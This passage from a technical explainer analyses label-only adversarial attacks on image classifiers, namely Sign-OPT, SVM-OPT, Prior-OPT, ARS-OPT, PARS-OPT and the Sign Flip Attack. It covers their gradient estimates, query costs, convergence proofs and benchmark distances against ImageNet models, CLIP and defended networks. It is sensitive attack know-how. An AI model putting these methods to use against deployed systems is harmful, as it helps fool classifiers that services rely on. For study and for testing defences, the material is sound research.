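| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 224 × 224 colour | 150,528 | 0.029 | 0.036 |

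The original Sign-OPT draws its vectors independently, so they overlap slightly. This makes almost no difference for large images, but for MNIST it lowers the cosine from 0.40 to about 0.37.

The accuracy of Sign-OPT's gradient estimate seems to depend far more on the number of vectors tested than on the use of signs, although Ma and colleagues write that using signs "significantly reduces the accuracy". By their formula, with 200 vectors and a 224 × 224 image, the sign estimate is 88.3° from the true gradient, and an estimate from exact slopes would be 87.9° away. Both angles are large because 200 vectors cover very little of a space with 150,528 dimensions. An attacker who wants a much better estimate needs better vectors to test, such as gradients from a surrogate model, which a later attack adds.

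Signs need π/2 times as many vectors as exact slopes to reach the same cosine, but each sign takes only one query. Matching exact slopes along 200 vectors therefore takes 314 signs, or 314 queries. The exact slopes would take 1,400 queries at seven each, or 3,400 at the 17 each that a tight tolerance requires. Signs use fewer queries whenever an exact slope takes more than about 1.6. An attacker who sees scores can measure a slope in the score with one extra query, so this advantage is specific to the label-only setting.

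### How an estimate 88° off still makes progress

A flat boundary shows how such a poor estimate can still be useful. Let φ again be the angle between θ and the shortest path to the boundary, so the distance along θ is the minimum distance divided by cos φ. If the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is γ, and the line search finds the best step, then each step multiplies sin²φ by 1 − γ², removing a small but fixed fraction of the remaining error.

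For Sign-OPT on a 224 × 224 image, γ² averages about 0.00085. Starting near 90°, where almost every random direction lies, Sign-OPT takes 339 steps of 285 queries each, or about 97,000 queries, to bring the distance down to twice the minimum. OPT uses exact slopes, but along only 20 vectors, so its γ² is about 0.00013. It needs 2,165 steps, or about 920,000 queries, 9.5 times as many.

Progress per step is proportional to γ², so a 20% lower cosine reduces it by 36%. This loss is small compared with the saving in queries.

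q should also not be too small, because the line search takes about 85 queries however many vectors the attacker tests. With q = 20, it would use most of the query budget. Cheng, Singh and colleagues found in experiments that small values of q gave noisy estimates and slow progress, while large values required many queries for each estimate. The final distance hardly depended on q. They chose 200 after trying several values on a few images.

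### SVM-OPT

The signs also rule out many candidate gradients. If tilting towards u shortens the distance, the true gradient must have a negative inner product with u, so each test eliminates half of all possible directions. SVM-OPT, a variant in the same paper, looks for a vector z that agrees with every recorded sign. Many vectors do, and it takes the shortest z for which

yᵢ · (z · uᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i,

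where yᵢ is the sign recorded for uᵢ. This is the problem that a support vector machine (SVM) solves when it separates two classes of points with the widest possible gap. The paper prints the constraint as z · uᵢ ≥ yᵢ, which must be a slip, because it would allow z to disagree with the negative signs.

SVM-OPT and Sign-OPT performed almost identically on MNIST and CIFAR-10 because they compute nearly the same estimate. If the vectors uᵢ have length 1 and lie at right angles, each constraint restricts only the component of z along one vector. The shortest z that satisfies every constraint has a component of size 1 along each vector, so it is the sum of the vectors, each multiplied by its sign, which is Sign-OPT's estimate. In high dimensions, 200 random vectors are nearly at right angles, so the SVM can improve little on that estimate.

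Ma and colleagues later found that Sign-OPT, the simpler method, did slightly better than SVM-OPT. In untargeted attacks on a vision transformer (ViT), using 1,000 ImageNet images, the mean L2 distance after 10,000 queries was 4.57 for Sign-OPT and 5.07 for SVM-OPT. In targeted attacks, the distances after 20,000 queries were 8.27 and 10.32. There is no geometric reason for a gap of this size, so it may come from differences in implementation.

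### The convergence bound

Cheng, Singh and colleagues also proved a convergence theorem. It assumes that g is smooth, that its gradient is never longer than some fixed limit, and that the errors in the gradient estimates have a symmetric distribution with a single peak. After T steps, the expected length of the gradient is at most of order

√d/√T + d/√q.

The first term shrinks as the attack takes more steps. The second depends only on d and q, so the theorem does not guarantee that the gradient approaches zero, even if the attack runs indefinitely. For a 224 × 224 image with q = 200, the second term is about 10,600, while the first is about 12 after 1,000 steps. Reducing the second term to 1 would require q = d², or about 23 billion queries per step.

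These figures leave out constants, but including them does not improve the bound. In the proof, the second term also contains the limit that the theorem assumes on the gradient's length. At image dimensions, the theorem therefore gives the gradient's length an upper bound more than 10,000 times this limit. This is weaker than the assumption itself, so it does not show whether the attack works.

Other sign-based methods have a similar problem. *ZO-AdaMM* (2019) notes that the earlier ZO-signSGD is guaranteed to converge only to a neighbourhood of a solution. *Sign-SZPO* (2025), which applies a sign-based estimator to reinforcement learning from preferences, still describes such estimators as understudied. The standard method of proof does not cover them, so the paper uses a new one to show that its algorithm matches the convergence rate of ordinary zeroth-order methods in the limit.

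Xu and colleagues prove a much better rate for Sign-OPT: if g is smooth and convex, the gap between the current distance and the shortest one shrinks in proportion to (ln T)/T, with no residual error term. A convex function never rises above the straight line between two of its values. But g ignores the length of θ, which makes it non-convex even for a flat boundary. If the boundary is one unit away along the first axis, the direction (0.1, 0) has a distance of 1 and the direction (1, 1) a distance of 1.41, but their midpoint, (0.55, 0.5), has a distance of 1.35, well above the average of 1.21. Convexity is a reasonable assumption only for small sideways turns near a good direction, so the rate might describe the last stage of an attack, but not its earlier progress from a random start.

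### Results against OPT and C&W

The main experiments used 100 random images from each dataset and the same kinds of network as the OPT experiments, with q = 200 throughout. The baselines included OPT, the white-box C&W attack and Guessing Smart, a version of Boundary Attack that favours kinds of perturbation likely to succeed. Guessing Smart can use a surrogate model, but Cheng, Singh and colleagues turned this off to make the comparison fair.

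| Dataset and queries | OPT | Guessing Smart | Sign-OPT | C&W (white-box) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4,000 | 3.65 (3%) | 1.74 (41%) | 1.54 (46%) | 0.88 (99%) |
| MNIST, 14,000 | 1.76 (36%) | 1.68 (43%) | 1.09 (94%) | |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 | 0.77 (37%) | 0.29 (75%) | 0.26 (73%) | 0.25 (85%) |
| CIFAR-10, 12,000 | 0.33 (61%) | 0.24 (80%) | 0.13 (95%) | |
| ImageNet, 4,000 | 83.85 (2%) | 16.69 (12%) | 23.19 (8%) | 1.51 (80%) |
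| ImageNet, 30,000 | 16.77 (14%) | 13.27 (12%) | 2.99 (50%) | |
| ImageNet, 160,000 | 4.27 (34%) | 12.88 (12%) | 1.21 (90%) | |

*Mean L2 distance for untargeted attacks, with the success rate in brackets. The distance limits for success are 1.5 on MNIST, 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3.0 on ImageNet. C&W does not use queries, so it has one result per dataset.*

Sign-OPT beat OPT in every row. On ImageNet, it reached a mean distance of 2.99 after 30,000 queries, whereas OPT was at 4.27 after 160,000. In the original OPT experiments, OPT needed about eight times as many queries as Sign-OPT did here to reach a similar distance. The two experiments used different images, but the ratio agrees with the flat-boundary estimate and the five- to tenfold saving the paper reports.

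Guessing Smart was slightly ahead on ImageNet at 4,000 queries, but it barely improved after that. With a few thousand queries, neither attack did well on large photographs. At about 285 queries per step, 4,000 queries allow only 14 changes of direction.

Sign-OPT also reached smaller mean distances than C&W on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, although C&W uses the model's weights. The CIFAR-10 result is weak evidence that Sign-OPT is the stronger attack, because C&W's mean distance was 0.25 in this comparison but 0.101 in the OPT experiments, on the same type of network with the same accuracy. That earlier distance is smaller than Sign-OPT's 0.13. C&W's performance depends heavily on its settings, as the OPT experiments had already shown on ImageNet. Still, the results show that an attacker with only labels can come close to a standard white-box attack, given enough queries.

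The saving was similar for targeted attacks on MNIST. C&W's average distance was 1.51, which Sign-OPT matched after about 12,000 queries. The other label-only attacks needed more than 120,000.

These distances are all in the L2 norm. Sign-OPT does less well under L-infinity limits. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* reports that, under these limits, attacks that estimate a gradient have particular trouble in high dimensions.

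### Separating the cheap test from the estimator

Unlike OPT, Sign-OPT tests each vector with one query, and it combines the results differently. To separate the effects of these two changes, Cheng, Singh and colleagues adapted ZO-signSGD, which they describe as a score-based attack. As Liu and colleagues define it, ZO-signSGD estimates the whole gradient and then replaces every entry with +1 or −1. Sign-OPT takes only the sign of each slope and leaves the entries of the random vectors unchanged.

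The first adapted version estimated the slopes of g by binary search, as OPT does, and then took the sign of every entry. It was inefficient. The second replaced the binary searches with the single-query test and needed far fewer queries, so the test is also useful outside Sign-OPT. Sign-OPT still did better than the second version.

The remaining difference is what one would expect from discarding information twice. At image dimensions, each entry of the estimate is mostly noise, with a slight bias in the right direction. Replacing each entry with +1 or −1 gives the weakest biases the same weight as the strongest and multiplies the cosine by roughly another 0.80. For a 224 × 224 image with q = 200, the cosine falls from 0.029 to about 0.023.

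### A rough tie with HopSkipJump

HopSkipJump also weights random perturbations by +1 or −1, but it perturbs a boundary point in every direction, including towards and away from the original image. Sign-OPT's test points all lie at the same distance from the original, so it measures the boundary's slope only in directions perpendicular to the line from the original image. Otherwise, the two methods get much the same information from a similar number of queries.

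Cheng, Singh and colleagues found Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump comparable on MNIST and CIFAR-10. HopSkipJump was slightly faster at first, but Sign-OPT sometimes ended with a smaller distance. Later experiments by Ma and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues, with 1,000 ImageNet images per model, mostly agree. The table gives mean L2 distances for three models. The results for ViT, a vision transformer, are from Ma and colleagues. Those for Swin, also a vision transformer, and Inception-v4, a convolutional network, are from Xu and colleagues.

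| Model and attack | Queries | HopSkipJump | Sign-OPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4, untargeted | 2,000 | 44.53 | 48.23 |
| | 10,000 | 11.65 | 8.79 |
| ViT, untargeted | 2,000 | 19.39 | 25.29 |
| | 10,000 | 5.64 | 4.57 |
| Swin, untargeted | 2,000 | 45.86 | 53.40 |
| | 10,000 | 10.64 | 9.90 |
| Inception-v4, targeted | 2,000 | 79.00 | 65.20 |
| | 20,000 | 19.52 | 16.28 |
| ViT, targeted | 2,000 | 44.85 | 41.87 |
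| | 20,000 | 8.92 | 8.27 |
| Swin, targeted | 2,000 | 50.96 | 44.91 |
| | 20,000 | 12.75 | 19.95 |

In untargeted attacks, HopSkipJump was ahead at 2,000 queries on all three models and behind at 10,000. In targeted attacks, Sign-OPT led throughout on two models, but on Swin it started well and then fell far behind.

Sign-OPT also made little progress on CLIP after the first 5,000 queries. In untargeted attacks by Ma and colleagues, its mean distance fell from 40.3 at 5,000 queries to 35.7 at 10,000, and its success rate within a distance limit of 12.3 rose from 17.4% to 19.4%. On ViT, its mean distance at 10,000 queries was 4.57, so the attack's performance depends strongly on the model.

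## Prior-OPT and ARS-OPT: better estimates from a second model and from momentum

Sign-OPT tests 200 random vectors per step, yet on a 224 × 224 photograph its estimate of the gradient of g is about 88° from the true one. Two later attacks get better estimates from a similar number of queries. Prior-OPT, which Ma and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2025, also tests directions computed on a surrogate model. ARS-OPT, from Xu and colleagues, needs no surrogate and uses momentum to combine the estimates from successive steps. PARS-OPT, a variant in the same paper, uses both a surrogate and momentum.

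### A surrogate's guess at the gradient

The simplest way to use a surrogate is a transfer attack. The attacker runs a white-box attack such as PGD on the surrogate and hopes that the resulting image also fools the target. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) defines such an attack as making no queries to the target while it generates the image. The attacker therefore can't correct the image during generation when the two models differ. Prior-OPT takes only a guess at the gradient from the surrogate, which Ma and colleagues call a transfer-based prior, or prior for short, and uses the target's labels to decide how much weight to give it.

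The ideal prior is the gradient of the surrogate's own boundary distance, written here as g_s(θ). Binary search on the surrogate finds g_s without querying the target, but it returns a number and not a gradient. The surrogate's margin, however, does have a gradient that the attacker can compute. Let h(θ, λ) be that margin at distance λ along θ, which is the C&W loss with its sign reversed. On the boundary the margin is zero, so

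h(θ, g_s(θ)) = 0

for every direction near the current one. A small turn of θ changes h directly and also moves the boundary, and the two effects must cancel:

∇θh + (∂h/∂λ) ∇g_s = 0, so ∇g_s = −∇θh / (∂h/∂λ).

The margin decreases as the ray crosses the boundary, so ∂h/∂λ is negative and ∇g_s is a positive multiple of ∇θh. The attacker therefore finds the surrogate's boundary point by binary search, holds λ fixed at that point, and computes ∇θh by backpropagation.

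We can check the formula on the cat-and-dog classifier, whose margin is 0.6 − 0.2a − 0.6b. In the direction (1, 0), the boundary is at λ = 3, where ∇θh is (0, −1.8) and ∂h/∂λ is −0.2. The formula then gives (0, −9) as the gradient of the distance, which matches the true slope in the OPT example.

The proof uses the implicit function theorem and requires a smooth margin, a surrogate that classifies the original image correctly, a ray that reaches the boundary, and a non-zero ∂h/∂λ. Ma and colleagues call these assumptions weak. The last assumption fails when a ray only grazes an adversarial region, because the margin then touches zero and rises again. In the earlier disc example, g jumps at these directions.

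In a targeted attack, there is also a risk that a ray that reaches the class "bus" in the target model never reaches "bus" in the surrogate, which would make g_s infinite. Ma and colleagues therefore choose a substitute target class for the surrogate. If the target model's "bus" region begins at distance 12, they check the surrogate's label at distance 13 on the same ray. If that label is "truck", the prior is the gradient of the surrogate's distance to "truck". If it is still the original class, they search the ray out to a distance of 200 and use the first wrong label they find. The prior may therefore describe a different boundary from the one the attacker is trying to approach.

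### Combining priors with random vectors

Suppose the attacker has s priors and q − s random vectors. The best gradient estimate the attacker can build from these q vectors is the projection of the true gradient onto the subspace they span. If the vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the attacker can compute this projection by multiplying each vector by the slope of g along it and adding the results.

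Random vectors are already nearly at right angles to each other, but the gradients of two similar surrogates may not be. Gram-Schmidt orthonormalisation puts all the vectors at right angles by taking them in order, subtracting from each one its overlap with the earlier ones, and rescaling what is left to length 1. The priors come first, so the random vectors add only directions that the priors do not cover.

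A second surrogate helps most when its errors differ from those of the first. Suppose two priors each have a cosine of 0.3 with the true gradient and a cosine of 0.8 with each other. After Gram-Schmidt, the second has a cosine of (0.3 − 0.8 × 0.3)/0.6 = 0.1 with the gradient. The squared cosines add, so the projection onto both priors has a cosine of √(0.09 + 0.01) = 0.32, barely above the 0.3 from one prior. If the two priors were at right angles, the cosine would be 0.42.

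### Why signs waste a good prior

The exact projection needs q slopes, and each slope takes a binary search. Prior-Sign-OPT, the simpler of the two attacks in the paper, replaces every slope with its sign, as Sign-OPT does. For one prior whose cosine with the gradient is α, the expected cosine of the resulting estimate is

(1/√q) · [ |α| + (q − 1) · √(1 − α²) · Γ((d−1)/2) / (√π · Γ(d/2)) ].

Ma and colleagues use q = 200, including the priors. For d = 150,528 and α = 0.3, the bracket is 0.30 + 0.39, and dividing by √200 gives a cosine of 0.049. This is better than Sign-OPT's 0.029 but much worse than the prior alone. The exact projection would have a cosine of about 0.30.

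The signs give all 200 vectors the same weight. This does little harm among the random vectors, whose slopes are similar in size, but the prior is typically more than a hundred times better aligned than any of them. Even a perfect prior, with α = 1, would give an estimate with a cosine of only 1/√200, or 0.07. On CIFAR-10 images, where random vectors are more informative, Ma and colleagues calculate that a prior with a cosine above 0.61 makes Prior-Sign-OPT's estimate worse than it would be with no prior.

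### Prior-OPT measures a few slopes exactly

Prior-OPT first tests each random vector with one query and adds the vectors up with the resulting signs, as in Sign-OPT. It scales the sum to length 1 to get a single direction, v. It then measures the slope of g along v and along each prior by binary search, multiplies each direction by its slope, and adds them. With one prior, the result is the exact projection of the gradient onto the plane containing the prior and v.

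The table gives the expected cosines for a 224 × 224 image with q = 200 and one prior, calculated with the formulas of Ma and colleagues.

| Cosine of the prior | Sign-OPT | Prior-Sign-OPT | Prior-OPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| 0.01 | 0.029 | 0.030 | 0.031 |
| 0.1 | 0.029 | 0.036 | 0.104 |
| 0.3 | 0.029 | 0.049 | 0.301 |
| 0.6 | 0.029 | 0.066 | 0.600 |

Progress on a flat boundary is proportional to the square of the cosine. If a prior kept the cosine at 0.3 throughout, a search starting from a nearly perpendicular direction would reach twice the minimum distance in about three steps, whereas Sign-OPT needs 339.

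Priors add few queries. With s priors, one estimate takes q − s sign tests and s + 1 binary searches. At 17 queries per search, one prior raises the total for an estimate from 200 queries to 233. Including the line search of about 85 queries, a whole step takes 318 queries instead of 285, or 12% more. With five priors, a step takes 34% more. Prior-OPT also runs more slowly, taking 342 seconds for 10,000 queries against a ResNet-101, compared with 112 for Sign-OPT.

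In theory, a useless prior does little harm, because its measured slope is close to zero and it gets almost no weight. If the prior points the wrong way, its slope is negative, which reverses it. Ma and colleagues calculate that Prior-OPT's estimate is better than Sign-OPT's whenever α² exceeds about 2/(πd). For a 224 × 224 image, this means an absolute cosine above 0.002, the average for a random vector. The prior needs a cosine of about 0.01 to also make up for the 12% of extra queries.

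The random vectors are still necessary. In targeted attacks on GC ViT, a vision transformer, Ma and colleagues tried a version of Prior-Sign-OPT that used two priors and no random vectors. Its mean L2 distance stayed at 37.8 from 5,000 queries onwards. After 20,000 queries, Sign-OPT, which uses only random vectors, reached 13.2, and Prior-Sign-OPT with both priors and random vectors reached 11.4.

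### Results with one or more surrogates

The main experiments covered eight ImageNet models. An attack counted as successful if it found an adversarial image within an L2 distance of √(0.001d) from the original. For 224 × 224 images, this limit is 12.3, or about eight brightness steps per value.

Prior-OPT uses a surrogate model and Sign-OPT does not, so beating Sign-OPT does not by itself show that Prior-OPT is the better algorithm. SQBA is a fairer baseline. *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack* (Park, Miller and McLaughlin, 2024) introduces it for attackers who have both labels and a surrogate. SQBA follows the surrogate's gradient until progress stalls, then switches to HopSkipJump's random estimate, and never blends the two. The paper assumes that the attacker already has a surrogate that behaves much like the target, since pre-trained models are easy to download.

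| Target (surrogate) | Sign-OPT | SQBA | Prior-Sign-OPT | Prior-OPT | Prior-OPT, two surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 (ResNet-50) | 4.75 | 3.56 | 3.02 | 2.16 | 1.98 |
| Inception-v4 (Inception-ResNet-v2) | 8.79 | 7.42 | 5.84 | 4.03 | 3.12 |
| ViT (ResNet-50) | 4.57 | 5.20 | 4.85 | 5.20 | 3.61 |
| Swin (ResNet-50) | 9.90 | 7.56 | 9.25 | 9.63 | 4.90 |

*Mean L2 distance for untargeted attacks after 10,000 queries. The first surrogate applies to every attack except Sign-OPT. The last column adds a second one.*

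The choice of surrogate mattered at least as much as the choice of attack. When the target and the surrogate were both convolutional networks, Prior-OPT did much better than the other attacks. On ResNet-101 it reached a distance of 4.19 after 3,000 queries, while Sign-OPT was still at 4.75 after 10,000. When the target was a vision transformer and the only surrogate was a ResNet-50, Prior-OPT did worse than Sign-OPT on ViT and worse than SQBA on Swin. Replacing the ResNet-50 with ConViT, itself a vision transformer, reduced Prior-OPT's distance to 3.75 on ViT and 5.56 on Swin, compared with 4.45 and 5.88 for SQBA with the same surrogate.

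Adding surrogates helped Prior-OPT, but with diminishing gains. On Swin, its distance fell from 9.63 with one surrogate to 4.90 with two, 3.69 with three, 2.85 with four and 2.58 with five. On ResNet-101, the fifth surrogate made no difference.

The attacker can also use the surrogate to choose the starting direction by running PGD on it first. Against ResNet-101, this reduced Prior-OPT's distance after 1,000 queries from 18.4 to 4.9, though after 10,000 queries the two versions were almost equal. SQBA with the same start had a larger distance than Prior-OPT after 1,000 queries, at 6.9.

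The largest gains came on CLIP, where Sign-OPT made little progress. Ma and colleagues turned CLIP into a 1,000-class classifier by comparing each image with text prompts for the class names. Their surrogates were trained on ImageNet labels, while CLIP was trained on image-text pairs. After 10,000 queries, Prior-OPT succeeded on 51.4% of the images with one surrogate, a ResNet-50, and on 89.8% with five, compared with 19.4% for Sign-OPT. A surrogate can therefore be useful even if its training differs greatly from the target's.

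Targeted attacks gave a different ranking. The table compares mean L2 distances after 20,000 queries, with two surrogates for the attacks that use them.

| Target | Sign-OPT | Prior-Sign-OPT | Prior-OPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4 | 16.28 | 10.77 | 17.98 |
| ViT | 8.27 | 7.54 | 12.65 |

Prior-OPT started well on Inception-v4, with a distance of 42.6 after 2,000 queries against Sign-OPT's 65.2, but ended behind an attack that uses no surrogate. Ma and colleagues suggest that when the priors are poor, the benefit of the binary searches does not justify the queries they use. That can explain only part of the gap, because two priors add only about 17% to the queries per step, and on ViT Sign-OPT had already reached a distance of 10.13 after 15,000 queries. Errors in the measured slopes may also matter, since they can give a poor prior too much weight. Prior-Sign-OPT avoids this problem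 because it never gives a prior more weight than one random vector.

The L-infinity results were mixed too. After 10,000 queries on ViT, the mean L-infinity distance was 0.064 for Sign-OPT and 0.106 for Prior-OPT with two surrogates. On Swin, Prior-OPT did slightly better than Sign-OPT (0.120 against 0.128), but Prior-Sign-OPT did better than both (0.088).

### ARS-OPT: estimating the gradient further along

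Sign-OPT and Prior-OPT discard each gradient estimate after using it, whereas momentum methods keep a running combination of past steps. If each estimate has a small component along the true gradient and a large random error, the useful components add up over many steps while the errors partly cancel.

ARS-OPT adapts Nesterov and Spokoiny's accelerated random search. OPT had used their simpler random gradient-free method. ARS-OPT tracks two vectors, the search direction θ and a momentum vector m, which starts equal to θ. Each step works as follows.

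1. It forms a look-ahead direction between the two, θ̃ = (1 − τ)θ + τm, where τ is a weight between 0 and 1.
2. It measures g(θ̃) by binary search, tests q random vectors around θ̃ with one query each, and combines them into a vector v of length 1, as Sign-OPT does.
3. It measures the slope of g along v by a second binary search. Multiplying v by this slope gives the first gradient estimate, g₁.
4. It multiplies g₁ by d/(2(q − 1)/π + 1) to get a second estimate, g₂.
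5. It updates both vectors: θ becomes θ̃ − g₁/L, and m becomes m − (ζ/τ)g₂. Here L is an upper limit on how fast the gradient can change, and ζ is a step size that depends on L, d and q.

The two estimates point the same way but differ greatly in length. Because v is almost perpendicular to the gradient, g₁ captures very little of it. For a 224 × 224 image with q = 200, the average of g₁ over all random choices is the true gradient multiplied by 0.00085. g₂ is g₁ multiplied by about 1,180 to correct this, so it equals the true gradient on average, although any single g₂ is mostly noise. The convergence proof requires an estimate with the correct average when updating the momentum vector m. The small step size ζ limits how far the noise can move m.

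The weight τ comes from the equation τ² = ζγ(1 − τ), where γ shrinks at every step. As γ shrinks, so does τ, and the momentum vector m takes longer steps relative to θ. Later estimates therefore move m further than early ones of the same size.

ARS-OPT does not use a line search because L fixes the step size. One step takes about 234 queries at the earlier rates, compared with 285 for Sign-OPT, but the attacker must choose a suitable L in advance.

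### What the convergence theorem promises

Xu and colleagues prove that if g is smooth and convex, the expected gap between the current distance and the shortest one shrinks at least as fast as 1/T² after T steps, compared with (ln T)/T for Sign-OPT. The theorem applies to an idealised version of the algorithm. The practical version approximates some quantities and limits the length of g₁.

As the Sign-OPT section showed, g is not convex even for a flat boundary. The constants also matter. The theorem bounds the gap by a fixed starting value divided by

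(1 + ½√γ₀ · Σ√ζ)²,

where γ₀ is the initial value of γ and the sum runs over all steps. For a 224 × 224 image with q = 200 and γ₀ = L, each step adds about 0.0004 to the number inside the brackets. A budget of 10,000 queries allows 43 steps, which makes the divisor 1.04. At that budget the theorem guarantees practically no progress, and the case for momentum rests on the experiments.

### PARS-OPT: momentum with priors

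PARS-OPT computes surrogate gradients at θ, makes them perpendicular to one another and to the random vectors, and measures the slope along each one at the look-ahead direction, as Prior-OPT would. Both g₁ and g₂ include these priors. Only the random part of g₂ needs the large correction, because the attack measures the slope along each prior directly.

The step size ζ now depends on D, the share of the gradient's squared length that the priors capture. A single prior with a cosine of 0.3 has D = 0.09, which makes √ζ about 11 times as large as without a prior. The attacker has to estimate D from slopes measured at θ. With one prior, these measurements bring the total to about 284 queries per step, roughly as many as Sign-OPT uses.

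### Results with momentum

Xu and colleagues compared their attacks with 13 others. The variant ARS-OPT-S draws its random vectors from a subspace of 3 × 56 × 56 = 9,408 dimensions. This is a sixteenth of the full dimension for a 224 × 224 image, so the estimate's cosine with the true gradient is up to four times higher, depending on how much of the gradient lies in the subspace.

| Target and attack | Sign-OPT | ARS-OPT | ARS-OPT-S | Prior-OPT | PARS-OPT |
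|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4, untargeted | 8.79 | 9.30 | 3.92 | 3.12 | 3.05 |
| Swin, untargeted | 9.90 | 7.21 | 3.99 | 4.90 | 3.23 |
| CLIP, untargeted | 35.71 | 24.02 | | 10.43 | 8.38 |
| Inception-v4, targeted | 16.28 | 12.69 | 7.38 | 17.98 | 12.32 |
| Swin, targeted | 19.95 | 6.96 | 3.79 | 18.33 | 6.90 |

*Mean L2 distance after 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 20,000 for targeted ones. Prior-OPT and PARS-OPT use two surrogates, and the other three attacks use none.*

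Sign-OPT and ARS-OPT use the same information, so the difference in their results comes from the algorithm. Momentum helped in four of the five rows, most in targeted attacks on Swin, where it cut the distance by almost two thirds. It made the result slightly worse in untargeted attacks on Inception-v4.

In untargeted attacks, the surrogates helped more than momentum did. On CLIP, ARS-OPT raised the success rate from Sign-OPT's 19.4% to 30.7%, while PARS-OPT reached 78.8%. In targeted attacks, the surrogates added almost nothing to momentum. On Swin, PARS-OPT with two surrogates reached 6.90, and ARS-OPT with none reached 6.96. With only a ResNet-50 as the surrogate, PARS-OPT did slightly worse, at 7.29.

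ARS-OPT-S, which uses no surrogate, had the best targeted results. It assumes that the useful directions for images lie largely in the smaller subspace, so the fairest comparison is with attacks that make a similar assumption, such as QEBA, a version of HopSkipJump that samples from a subspace. In untargeted attacks, QEBA did slightly better on Inception-v4 (3.66 against 3.92) but much worse on Swin (7.02 against 3.99). It also did much worse in both targeted comparisons.

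### Defended models

Both groups also ran untargeted L2 attacks on defended models. Ma and colleagues tested adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples, and TRADES, a variant that balances accuracy on normal images against robustness. Prior-OPT with two surrogates found the smallest changes on ImageNet. Xu and colleagues tested adversarial training and MIMIR, a newer defence that they describe as the state of the art on the RobustBench leaderboard, and their own attacks performed best.

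The surrogates in these experiments had also gone through adversarial training. In the ImageNet tests of Ma and colleagues, the surrogates and the defended targets shared an architecture, ResNet-50. An attacker who knows which defence a service uses could prepare such a surrogate, but one who sees only labels would have to guess the defence. These results are therefore useful for testing a defence against a well-informed attacker, but less informative about attacks on an unknown system.

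## The Sign Flip Attack: changing signs at random under an L-infinity limit

The Sign Flip Attack reduces the L-infinity norm of an adversarial change without estimating a gradient. It starts from a large change that already fools the model, then repeatedly tries to shrink it and flip the signs of a few entries, keeping each result that still fools the model. *Boosting Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Random Sign Flip* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the attack because earlier label-only attacks needed many queries and did poorly under L-infinity limits.

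Let δ be the current change to the original image x0, so that the altered image is x0 + δ. The attack searches for the δ with the smallest L-infinity norm, ‖δ‖∞, for which x0 + δ is adversarial. It stops once ‖δ‖∞ is at most ε. OPT and Sign-OPT measure the distance to the boundary each time they change the search direction. Sign Flip uses binary search only once, at the start, to bring the first adversarial image closer to the original.

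### One iteration

Each iteration makes two attempts to change δ, and each attempt takes one query.

The first attempt, the project step, makes δ smaller. The attack adds a small number α or its negative at random to each entry of δ, then clips each entry to lie between −(‖δ‖∞ − α) and ‖δ‖∞ − α. If the resulting image is still adversarial, the attack keeps the new δ, whose largest entry is smaller by α. Otherwise it goes back to the old δ.

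The second attempt, the sign flip step, reverses the signs of about 0.1% of the entries of δ, chosen at random. This leaves ‖δ‖∞ unchanged. Again, the attack keeps the new δ only if the image is still adversarial.

In the cat-and-dog classifier, with margin 0.6 − 0.2a − 0.6b, suppose δ is (−1.6, 1.6) and α is 0.2. The margin is −0.04, so the label is "dog". The project step gives (−1.4, 1.4), where the margin is 0.04 and the label is "cat", so the attack rejects it. Flipping the second sign of δ would give (−1.6, −1.6), which is also labeled "cat". Flipping the first gives (1.6, 1.6), where the margin is −0.68. This is no closer to the original image, but it is well inside the dog region, so the next four project steps succeed and shrink δ to (0.8, 0.8). Its L-infinity distance is then 0.8, and the smallest possible is 0.75.

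The project step alone could not have found this solution, because it almost never changes a sign. Suppose the largest entries have size 0.10 and α is 0.004. The noise changes an entry of 0.10 to either 0.104 or 0.096, and clipping turns both into 0.096. An entry that has reached the limit therefore stays there as the limit shrinks. Noise moves only the smaller entries, and it can reverse a sign only if the entry is within α of zero. As the limit shrinks, more entries reach it, so δ moves towards a corner of the L-infinity ball, where every entry has the same size and only the signs differ.

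### Adjusting α and the flip probabilities

The attack starts with α = 0.004, about one brightness step, and adjusts it every ten iterations. It multiplies α by 1.5 if more than 70% of recent project steps succeeded and divides it by 1.5 if fewer than 30% did.

Every entry also has its own flip probability, which starts at 0.001 and stays between 0.0001 and 0.01. The attack uses the same two thresholds to decide when to raise or lower all these probabilities by 0.001. After each successful flip step, it also lowers the probability by 0.0001 for the entries it just flipped and raises it by 0.0001 for all the others. This makes the attack less likely to undo a change that worked.

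For ImageNet, the attack chooses the noise and the flips on a grid with half the image's height and width, then enlarges the result by interpolation, so it flips small patches of neighbouring pixels together. This makes sense if the best sign tends to be the same for neighbouring pixels. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) give evidence for this in *Prior Convictions*, where they find that the gradient of the loss tends to have similar values at nearby pixels.

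### Why corners are good places to search

If the margin is linear, the best change within an L-infinity limit is always at a corner. Each entry contributes separately to the margin, so the attacker should move every entry as far as the limit allows, in whichever direction lowers the margin. In the cat-and-dog example, the corner (0.75, 0.75) reaches the boundary with an L-infinity norm of 0.75, while the nearest boundary point in L2, (0.3, 0.9), has an L-infinity norm of 0.9.

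Neural networks are not linear, but Moon, An and Song (2019), in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, found a similar pattern in white-box attacks. They ran PGD to convergence on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, and most entries of the changes it produced were at the limit. Results on ImageNet were similar. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the usual L-infinity version of PGD moves every entry by the same amount at each step and clips any that pass the limit, which itself pushes entries towards the limit.

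Random sampling avoids this problem. On CIFAR-10, Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that changes sampled at random from the corners of the L-infinity ball fooled the model 43.0% of the time, compared with 18.2% for changes sampled at random from inside the ball.

A likely reason is that corners change every coordinate by the full perturbation limit. For a CIFAR-10 image with ε = 0.031, every corner is 1.72 from the original in L2, while a point drawn uniformly from the ball is typically 0.99 away. If the margin is linear in the input, random interior points would need a limit 1.73 times as large to shift it as much as random corners do.

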